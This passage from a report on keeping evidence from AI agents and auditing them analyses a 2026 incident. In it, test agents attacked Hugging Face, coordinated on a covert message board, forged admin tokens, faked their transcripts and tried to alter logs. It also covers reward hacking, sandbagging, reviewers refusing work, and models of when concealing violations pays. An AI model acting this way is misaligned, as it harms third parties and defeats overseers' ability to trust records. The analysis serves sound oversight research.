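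Judging each call separately can also understate the danger. If an attacker caused the outage, every call during it may be hostile, and 300 fraudulent refunds of 200 dollars would cost 60,000 dollars. The shop can limit this loss by capping unchecked refunds at, for example, 1,000 dollars per outage and stopping the agent once it reaches the cap. A business that could not survive a 50,000-dollar loss should stop its agent sooner than the rule implies, because the rule counts only the average loss and so treats one ruinous loss the same as many small ones.

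### Stopping an agent without destroying the evidence

Killing the payments agent's program erases its memory, which may hold a tool result it had not yet logged or code an intruder had loaded. Automatic restarts erase the memory before anyone can examine it.

The shop can often stop the agent's actions without removing its program. The policy decision point could answer that every request needs human approval. This is an ordinary answer, so a subverted agent would have little reason to suspect an investigation. That matters because some malicious software removes itself when something goes wrong. FireEye reported that if a controller failed and did not recover in time, Triton overwrote its own program with invalid data to hide the evidence.

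The shop can then suspend the program and copy its memory before shutting it down. Common tools for running software in containers, which are isolated environments on a shared machine, can freeze all the processes in a container. Shaw used this method to simulate a hung database. A frozen agent takes no actions, and its memory stays intact. But its connections to other machines will eventually time out, and freezing it does not preserve anything held by the company that runs the language model. The memory copy may contain passwords and keys, so it needs at least as much protection as a quarantined message.

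If an agent is already causing damage, waiting to copy its context may allow more harm than the evidence justifies. An agent that is sending out customer records through a route the policy check does not cover should lose its network access at once. An emergency stop loses little evidence if the operator already saves each context as the agent works.

A crashed monitor's memory also contains evidence, perhaps including the message that crashed it. The software that restarts the monitor should save a snapshot of that memory first. After the first crash or two, it should only count further crashes, because saving a snapshot every time could overload the machine, much as Cloudflare's debugging tools slowed its network.

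Stopping can also leave an action half finished. If the payments agent stops just after sending a refund, its records may not show whether the money moved, and a restarted agent might send it again. In Xu's trials with crashes and repeated requests, the three simpler versions of the software each repeated the action in 117 of 200 cases. The full version never did, because it gave each action a fixed identifier and the target system ignored repeats. The trials reused responses from only 24 invented cases, so the exact rates would not carry over to other systems.

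Xu switched off the step in which the software queries the target system about an interrupted action. No action ran twice, but in all 100 trials where the crash came just after the action, the software could not determine whether the action had taken effect. The shop therefore has to ask the payment company which refunds went through before it restarts the payments agent.

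## Has kept evidence exposed misbehaving agents?

Nobody recognised the first set of Triton logs as evidence of an intrusion, so keeping them did not help the plant. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face left a much larger record, which investigators have studied closely.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets cannot be broken into that way. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but some of those with impossible tasks found they could leave notes for each other on a shared server that supplied software packages. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the server this way, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging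 Face. They reached its production systems between 11 and 13 July.

METR is a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI let two of its staff, and one researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examine the agents' records at its offices for a total of six days.

### Alerts that did not stop the agents

OpenAI published its own technical report in August 2026, which lists several earlier signs of trouble.

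| Date in 2026 | What staff or tools noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | Agents were exchanging messages on the server again in June |
| 27 June | A security tool detected a scan of the research network, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents using a message board | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the run |
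| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of the package server | OpenAI took the server offline, saved its storage, and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual activity by accounts linked to the package server | OpenAI stopped ExploitGym and connected its agents to the Hugging Face break-in the next day |

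The monitoring worked on 27 June. Responders had identified both the test and the message board two weeks before the break-in, but a person decided that the agents could continue. Stopping that run might not have prevented the break-in, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from runs that began on or after 7 July. Agents in the new runs had built another message board by 8 July. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the first message board when they dealt with the compromised server.

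A monitor can also be too slow to stop misbehavior. AiNews describes a different OpenAI monitor, for internal coding agents, that rates each interaction within 30 minutes after it ends and alerts staff to possible problems. Many ExploitGym agents ran for days, so a monitor that waited for each run to end could have produced an accurate alert after the attack was over. OpenAI plans for the coding monitor to eventually check actions before they run.

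Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems, but OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in files they had saved from an outside storage account that the agents had used. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its response. While investigating, it had also found the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's package server. The matching records from the two companies showed that OpenAI's agents were the attackers, nine days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's machines.

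### What did the transcripts settle?

OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts. Each contained one agent's actions and its raw reasoning, the text a model writes while working out what to do. The investigators also received 1.2 million entries from the message board. More than a million of these were fragments of about 5,900 files, and about 63,000 were separate messages.

The reasoning was most useful for establishing motive. Without it, an investigator might have assumed that the agents wanted stolen answers to their tasks. METR used a language model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model classified 97 as interested in how ExploitGym scored their work, and about 60 as having joined mainly for that reason. METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

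The transcripts also contain many passages in which agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their task and continued anyway. A search found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them went on to do so.

An agent's stated reasons are still weak evidence of what caused its behaviour, so the HANSARD proposal requires replays. METR could not replay the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it and locked it away. The agreed scope also excluded how the behaviour arose in training. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI found its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings, which transcripts of the attack could not have established.

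OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report before publication. METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR also acknowledges that it weighed the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future. METR's account is more independent than OpenAI's, but OpenAI controlled which records METR could examine.

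### The first selection missed most of the attack

At first METR worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. To test how complete this set was, METR picked 100 messages at random from the board. Fifteen concerned the attack, and METR could find the author of only three in the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and concluded that the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

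OpenAI then gave METR all of the two models' transcripts from the relevant week that mentioned the message board's location. When METR repeated its test, it traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact actions that posted them, and six more to a likely author. METR also learned from the larger set that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared often on the board, was part of the name of an agent that had given other agents hundreds of assignments. METR had previously thought the word referred to a stage of some project.

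METR discovered only during this last visit that some of the transcripts were partly false. The agents wrongly believed that ExploitGym's scorer would read their transcripts to check for cheating, so they developed ways to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. METR found this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears to have printed "SPOOFTEST". An earlier search for deception had missed these cases, and the new search also missed at least one case that METR already knew about.

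All the false entries that METR found were small tests, and the steps an agent took to set up the deception were still visible earlier in its transcript. A more skilful deception might have left no obvious mismatch. Such entries would pass any hash-chain check, as would the false records that Dai and colleagues planted.

The transcripts also had gaps because agents' working environments sometimes reset, which erased recent activity. METR estimates that this removed 3 to 4% of what the agents did after finding the board. The transcripts also lacked a time for each action, though storing it would have taken almost no extra resources. METR reconstructed the times from moments when an agent had happened to check a clock. In a test on known times, half of these estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. OpenAI retrieved exact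 times for 20 actions and said it could not retrieve them all in the time available.

### Can investigators trust AI reviewers?

METR estimates that its analysis used about $400,000 worth of AI, which OpenAI provided for free. That is about $300 per transcript, far more than it costs to store one. ExploitGym had launched tens of thousands of agents, and reviewing 30,000 transcripts in the same depth would cost about $9 million.

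Most of the money went on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that read the transcripts, searched them for particular behaviour and wrote summaries. The investigators could not have read the material themselves in six days, but they had serious doubts about the model's work. It left a large amount of data out of one chart, and nobody noticed for some time. It also invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Its analysis ran to more than a thousand pages, was often hard to follow and did not always highlight the most important findings.

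The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's software and had given the change a harmless-sounding description. The AI reviewer's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When METR asked a second AI reviewer about the case, the reviewer replied that the first might have made the behaviour sound too serious, partly because other agents had approved the change.

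GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, running about 5% of the agents involved. METR did not catch the model lying in its analysis but writes that it might have missed a lie. The findings that people can check directly, such as quoted messages and matched authors, are therefore more reliable than the counts of motives and attitudes. Using another company's model for part of the review would have reduced the risk of collusion, but not of ordinary mistakes.

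### How much misbehaviour do AI reviewers catch?

In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) tested AI reviewers on transcripts that people had already judged. The transcripts came from MALT, a collection that METR assembled from models working on research and programming tasks. The reviewers included two older models, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and three newer ones, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

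The test covered reward hacking and sandbagging. Reward hacking means cheating to get a good score without doing the task properly. For example, OpenAI's o3 model had to solve a programming problem, and it altered the scoring software so that every answer would pass. Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability, for instance to hide a dangerous skill.

Hall and Thompson compared the reviewers at a false-alarm rate of 5%, meaning that each reviewer wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless transcripts. At that rate, the strongest reviewers caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging.

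As with the detector that Naagarajan and Streif tested, most flags would still be wrong if misbehaviour were rare. If 100 of 10,000 transcripts are bad, a reviewer that catches 80% of them makes 80 correct flags and 495 wrong ones. The share of correct flags is

80 / (80 + 495) ≈ 14%

Catching every bad transcript would raise the share of flags that are correct to only 17%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.5% would raise it to 62%. An operator whose staff must check every flag should therefore try to reduce false alarms first.

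Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested are not suited to catching almost every case, but are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. If the reviewer flags a share f of all transcripts, the estimated share of bad ones is

(f − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05)

In the example f is 5.75%, which gives the correct answer of 1%. But the estimate depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If the false-alarm rate were actually 4.5%, the same number of flags would mean that about 1.7% of transcripts were bad. An operator would need people to judge a large random sample of its own transcripts to measure the rate this precisely.

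The test was probably easier than a real investigation. For most of the sandbagging, researchers had told the models to sabotage their tasks and then removed those instructions from the models' reasoning. A model that sandbags without being told to might leave different signs. Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to review the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have worked, but an operator should find out whether it does before an incident.

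Küsters points out in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that detecting misbehaviour in one transcript is also much easier than running a useful alarm across millions. OpenAI's monitor for coding agents reviewed tens of millions of runs in about five months. At a 5% false-alarm rate, even 10 million runs would produce about half a million false alarms, so a monitor on that scale needs a much stricter threshold and will therefore miss more misbehaviour.

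### Did the unusual and unauthenticated data matter?

Most of the evidence in the Hugging Face case came from ordinary transcripts, so the case mainly supports keeping those transcripts in full. It is a narrower test of whether to keep anomalous inputs.

The message board consisted of anomalous inputs. Agents wrote messages as folder names on the package server, which stored them even though they had nothing to do with software packages. A routine clean-up of odd folder names would have erased the board. The copy OpenAI made also contained about 18.8 million other entries. METR estimated from a sample that more than 90% of these were connected with cheating on cybersecurity tasks and fewer than 5% came from ordinary use of the server.

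The messages were also unauthenticated, since any agent could post under any name. On 13 July, after an agent accidentally posted as another one, some agents began to sign their messages. By the end of that day they had posted 429 signed messages, compared with about 63,000 in total. If OpenAI had kept only the signed ones, it would have lost more than 99% of the conversation, including everything agents wrote before and during the main attack. METR could work out who wrote the unsigned messages because it also had the agents' transcripts. This is good evidence for keeping unauthenticated messages alongside other records that can identify the sender.

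In another part of the incident, refusing an input would have helped. On 26 June, agents sent the package server a forged login token with an invalid signature. Because of a software flaw, the server returned a valid token with administrator rights, which gave the agents administrator control of the server. A correct check would have refused the forgery. Logging the refusal could also have raised an early alarm, since an agent that only needs to install packages has no reason to present a forged administrator token.

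Leaving hostile material in a working system caused further harm. On 19 July, agents in a separate test found a stolen signing key and token-forging code that earlier agents had left on the package server, and used them to regain administrator control. OpenAI needed the material as evidence, but it should have been in a quarantine that no agent could read.

Agents with that much access could also have changed the evidence. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents gained control of the machines that ran the package server. METR found that agents had tried to edit or delete messages before 14 July, but it found no successful attempts. It had no transcripts from the later period, so it could not rule out changes made then. A daily copy, stored where the agents could not reach it, would have let METR check.

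In another case, an outsider's clean-up threatened the evidence. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had used a public German wiki as a message board to share advice on cheating in tests. The wiki's administrator began deleting their pages in alphabetical order. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, one agent then made a backup page with a name beginning "ZZZ" so that it would survive longer. The administrator had good reason to remove the pages but could have saved a copy of each first.

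OpenAI classed the wiki incident as misalignment, meaning that its models had not followed human intentions, and said that the industry had no standard for disclosing such events. It had treated the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident and disclosed it within a day of making the connection. How a company classifies an incident can therefore affect whether outsiders learn of it while they still have their own records. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident in which its AI agents* quotes OpenAI as saying that it was still notifying organisations its models had affected in less significant ways. Organisations that delete their logs after 30 days may have had none left to examine by the time they heard.

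## Does evidence that survives deter an agent from misbehaving?

OpenAI's records let investigators reconstruct much of the Hugging Face break-in, but the agents carried it out anyway. Evidence could also prevent misbehaviour if agents follow the rules when they expect to be caught. Economists have studied deterrence in people since the 1960s, and recent work extends their theory to AI agents that can hide what they do.

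### From criminals to AI agents

In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) assumed that a person commits an offence if its expected benefit exceeds what they could get by doing something else. A higher chance of punishment or a larger penalty reduces that benefit, so an authority can check less often if it raises the penalty. For example, dodging a 3-dollar fare carries an expected fine of 3 dollars whether inspectors check one passenger in ten and fine dodgers 30 dollars or check one in a hundred and fine them 300. Checking less often is cheaper, but some people cannot pay a large fine.

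Offenders can also spend money or effort to avoid being caught. Malik (1990) showed in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* that, because of these costs, the highest possible fine is not always best.

*When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) applies both ideas to AI. In its model, an agent chooses between an authorised action and a violation. An agent that chooses the violation also decides how much to conceal, for instance by rewriting its command history or using a part of the system that keeps fewer logs. The provider commits in advance to a probability of auditing the agent and sets the sanction for any violation an audit finds. The sanction is a penalty in the agent's training objective, the score that training pushes the agent to increase, so the penalty can be much larger than any fine a person could pay.

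### The deterrence threshold

Let g be the agent's gain from a violation, c the cost of concealing it, d the chance that an audit still finds it, and S the sanction. If the provider audits a share a of actions, the violation does not pay when

a × d × S ≥ g − c

An agent may have several ways to violate, and the provider has to deter the most tempting one. Gans and Holden therefore define the deterrence threshold as the largest value of (g − c)/d among the agent's options. The audit rate that the provider needs is

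a = threshold / S

*A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (2026) defines a similar ratio for computer networks that no single organisation runs, and also takes the maximum over all the ways to cheat.

The table uses illustrative numbers, with a gain of 10 and a sanction of 100.

| What the agent does | Net gain | Chance that an audit finds it | Audit rate needed |
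|---|---|---|---|
| Violates openly | 10 | 0.9 | 11% |
| Conceals part of the evidence at a cost of 2 | 8 | 0.3 | 27% |
| Erases all the evidence at a cost of 2 | 8 | 0 | No rate is enough |
| Tries to conceal, but the records are protected | 8 | 0.8 | 10% |

Deterring an agent that can either violate openly or conceal part of the evidence requires an audit rate of 27%. If protected records raise the chance of finding a concealed violation to 0.8, concealment becomes easier to deter than open violation, and the required rate falls back to the 11% that deters open violation.

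A larger sanction allows less frequent audits. Raising the sanction from 100 to 10,000 lowers the required audit rate from 27% to 0.27%. But if the agent can erase all the evidence for less than it gains from the violation, the threshold is infinite, and neither more audits nor a larger sanction can deter it. The provider then has to protect the evidence, make concealment harder, or reduce what the agent gains by violating.

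### Why more audits can catch fewer violations

Gans and Holden show that stronger auditing deters some violations and makes the remaining ones better hidden. Suppose half of the agents would gain 10 from a violation, half would gain 3, and all can conceal part of the evidence by giving up 2. The sanction is still 100.

At an audit rate of 3%, every agent does best by violating openly, so 1,000 opportunities lead to 1,000 violations, of which audits find 27. At 4%, agents that would gain 3 from a violation do better by complying. Agents that would gain 10 still violate, but they now do better by concealing it. Violations fall to 500, and audits find 6 of them.

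Violations have halved, but catches have fallen by 78%, so a provider that counted only catches would think the extra auditing had worked much better than it did. Concealment can also do damage itself, as when an agent breaks into another machine to delete a log. Gans and Holden find that an undeterred agent can therefore do more harm to others as the audit rate rises.

### What else do rare audits need?

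Surviving evidence is one of three conditions under which rare audits can deter every agent in the model. The agent must also be unable to learn of an audit before it acts. Suppose it can pay 1 to find out whether an audit is coming, and then violates only when none is. Its expected gain is

10 × (1 − a) − 1

which is positive unless the provider audits at least 90% of actions. The sanction has no effect, because the agent never violates when it would face an audit. Rare audits with severe sanctions are the most vulnerable to this, since the agent will usually find that no audit is coming.

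One solution is to wait until actions have happened before choosing which ones to audit. *Blindfold* (Zhu, Zuo and Sun, 2026) notes that such an audit cannot be detected in advance. However, the operator must keep records of every action, because it does not yet know which ones it will examine.

The third condition is that the sanction can be larger than the reward for the task. If an agent faces an impossible task and the most it can lose is the reward of 10, deterring an open violation would take an audit rate of 10/(0.9 × 10), or 111%, so even auditing everything would not be enough.

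Gans and Holden conclude that this condition failed in the Hugging Face case. The worst the agents expected was to lose credit for their tasks, and those that believed they were already disqualified had nothing more to lose. The provider had also fixed the scoring method in advance, so the agents could benefit from learning about it. Investigators observed attempts to alter the evidence of the main violation, but the evidence survived them.

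A provider can also reward an agent for stopping. If the agent received 8 for correctly reporting that a task was impossible, concealing a violation, which lowers its net reward by 2, would no longer leave it better off than stopping, and an audit rate of 22% would deter open violations. OpenAI has since announced that it will reward agents for identifying broken tasks or stopping safely. The provider has to check some of these reports, or agents may learn to describe difficult tasks as impossible.

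### Silent rejection as free concealment

We can infer from the model, although this is not one of its stated results, that if a system silently discards input that fails a check, an agent can hide evidence by making it fail the check. The agent gives up nothing by doing this, because the operator's own software destroys the evidence.

Suppose the shop's log drops malformed activity reports from the payments agent. A subverted agent could pay an improper refund and send a malformed report of it. If no other record exists, the chance of finding the violation is zero and hiding it has no downside for the agent, so the threshold is infinite. The oversized-number defect that Shaw found in Oathpost came close to this in fail-open sessions, where the only trace was a higher count of evidence gaps.

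More often, silent rejection would hide the failed attempts that came before a success. Suppose an agent tries twenty malformed refund requests before it finds one that the payment tool misreads. The successful request looks nearly normal, so an audit of that request alone has a 10% chance of exposing the scheme. If the agent would gain 10 from the scheme and face a sanction of 100 if caught, the shop would have to audit every refund to deter it. If the shop had kept the failed requests and they raised the chance of exposure to 80%, auditing 12.5% of refunds would be enough. Keeping only a count of the failures would probably require an audit rate between those two.

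Silent rejection matters less where someone else has a record, as the bank does for refunds. Keeping rejected messages does not justify punishing an agent for each one, since some come from honest mistakes or forgers. A penalty gives agents no reason to behave better if it falls on honest and subverted agents equally often. The shop can use a rejected message to decide what to audit, and penalize only violations that the audit confirms.

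### Do AI agents respond to sanctions?

The theory assumes that a sanction changes what the agent does. In a language model, this can happen without reasoning about punishment. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) use "incentivized" to mean only that training makes a behaviour more likely. They trained a small model to write code while a second model checked it, and adjusted the rewards of both as training went on. On programming tests, this reduced invented or false content by up to 52% compared with their best alternatives. However, those were mistakes that the model had no reason to hide from an investigator.

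*Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) reanalysed published training runs in which small models could write code that passed a visible test but failed additional ones. Some runs penalised the model when a probe, a detector that reads a model's internal activity, indicated deception. Without a penalty, 21 of 29 runs ended with a gap of more than 30 percentage points between the visible and additional tests, compared with 13 of 90 at the highest penalty. This suggests that penalties can improve behaviour, although a gap does not prove deliberate cheating.

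A low probe score was still poor evidence that a model had improved. Of the 119 penalised runs with low scores, 75 had a gap of more than 10 percentage points. Hochberg also describes an experiment in which researchers penalised a model whenever a second model detected it cheating. After prolonged training, the penalised model kept cheating but no longer revealed its intent in its reasoning.

Hochberg's own mathematical model explains how this can happen. Suppose cheating earns a reward of 1, which the agent loses if a monitor catches it. The penalty favours concealed cheating over open cheating if

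d_open − d_concealed > c

where the first two terms are the chances of catching each kind and c is the cost of concealment. If the monitor catches 90% of open cheating and 30% of concealed cheating, concealment is worthwhile at any cost below 0.6. An additional fine makes the advantage of concealment larger. A sufficiently large fine can still stop all cheating, but only if the monitor flags concealed cheating more often than it flags honest work. Repairing the flaw that makes cheating profitable avoids the problem, because concealed cheating then earns nothing either.

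Gans and Holden acknowledge that a sanction written into the training objective may not change how an agent ranks its options. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) describes AI systems' behaviour as a by-product of training that developers do not explicitly choose. If so, a provider has less control over an agent's aims than the model assumes.

The shop has even less control, because it did not train the model behind its payments agent. It can shut the agent down or revoke its access, but that threat may not change how a model behaves once its training is finished. A training penalty also has no effect on a person who has stolen the agent's credentials. That person is closer to Becker's offender, whom fines or prison might deter.

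### Does the agent know the odds, and does hiding cost it anything?

In Gans and Holden's model, the agent knows the true chance of an audit. The ExploitGym agents did not, since they tried to defeat a check that OpenAI's grader never performed. An agent that thinks it can beat an announced audit could therefore respond more by hiding its misbehavior than by complying.

An agent may also struggle to learn from rare audits. With a sanction of 10,000, an audit rate of 0.27% and a 30% chance that each audit finds the violation, the agent receives a sanction for about 1 in 1,250 violations. After 1,000 violations in training, there is still a 45% chance that it has never received a sanction, and in that case training would have rewarded every violation. Becker mentioned a common view among people with judicial experience that the probability of punishment affects offenders more than its severity,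 but he knew of no prominent theory that explained it.

The provider could audit more often in training than in use. But language models often recognise when someone is testing them, as Hochberg notes, so an agent might behave well only in training.

It is also uncertain how much of a burden concealment is to an AI agent. A human embezzler spends time and money on false accounts, but an agent that rewrites a log uses the provider's computers, and Gans and Holden point out that this need not burden the agent at all. If hiding part of the evidence were no burden, the required audit rate in the illustrative example would rise from 27% to 33%. If erasing all of it were no burden, no audit rate would deter the agent. An operator can't easily measure this burden, so keeping records out of the agent's reach is safer than relying on it.

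### Detection without deterrence

Detecting a violation requires that the evidence survive and that someone examine it. If the operator examines only a random sample, the agent must also be unable to tell in advance which actions will be in it. Detection does not require the agent to respond to sanctions, know the odds of being caught or lose anything by hiding the violation.

Suppose a subverted agent ignores sanctions and commits 20 violations. The shop audits a random 11% of the agent's actions, and each audit of a violation has an independent chance of finding it.

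| Chance that an audit finds the violation | Chance of catching at least one of the 20 |
|---|---|
| 0.8, with protected records | About 84% |
| 0.3, with partly concealed evidence | About 49% |
| 0, with no surviving evidence | 0% |

The shop could then stop the agent and look for the other violations. This helps most when the harm builds up gradually, but does little against a single fraudulent change to a supplier's bank details, which the shop has to block beforehand.

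Successful deterrence can weaken auditors' reason to look. In a simplified version of Agarwal and colleagues' model, suppose an audit costs 1, a catch is worth 20 to the auditor, and audits never make mistakes. Auditing is worthwhile only if more than 5% of actions are violations. If the agent gains 10 from a violation and the sanction is 100, then in equilibrium the auditor checks 10% of actions and 5% of actions are violations. Doubling the sanction halves the audit rate to 5% but leaves the violation rate at 5%. Gans and Holden avoid this by assuming that the provider commits to an audit rate in advance. The shop would similarly have to keep auditing even after its staff had found nothing for months.

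Using a monitor's findings to train an agent can also make the monitor less useful, because the agent may learn to avoid whatever the monitor detects. Hochberg reports that, for this reason, OpenAI leaves rewards unchanged for training samples that its misalignment monitors flag. The company gives up some possible deterrence so that the monitors keep working.

If a provider does train against a monitor and its alerts decline, a second monitor not used in training can help explain why. Suppose 10% of tasks contain concealed cheating, and neither monitor raises false alarms. If the training monitor catches 10% of these cases and the independent one catches 60%, they flag 1% and 6% of all tasks, respectively. The difference indicates that the cheating continues. If the monitors agree, the agent may have stopped cheating or may be evading both. An operator that keeps its records can make this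 comparison even if it acquires the second monitor months later.

An operator that never trains a model can create the same problem when it chooses between products. If the shop tested several payments agents and bought the one with the fewest alerts, it might get the most honest agent or the one whose misbehaviour its monitor was worst at detecting. The shop could find out which by having people examine a random sample of each agent's actions, including those that raised no alert.
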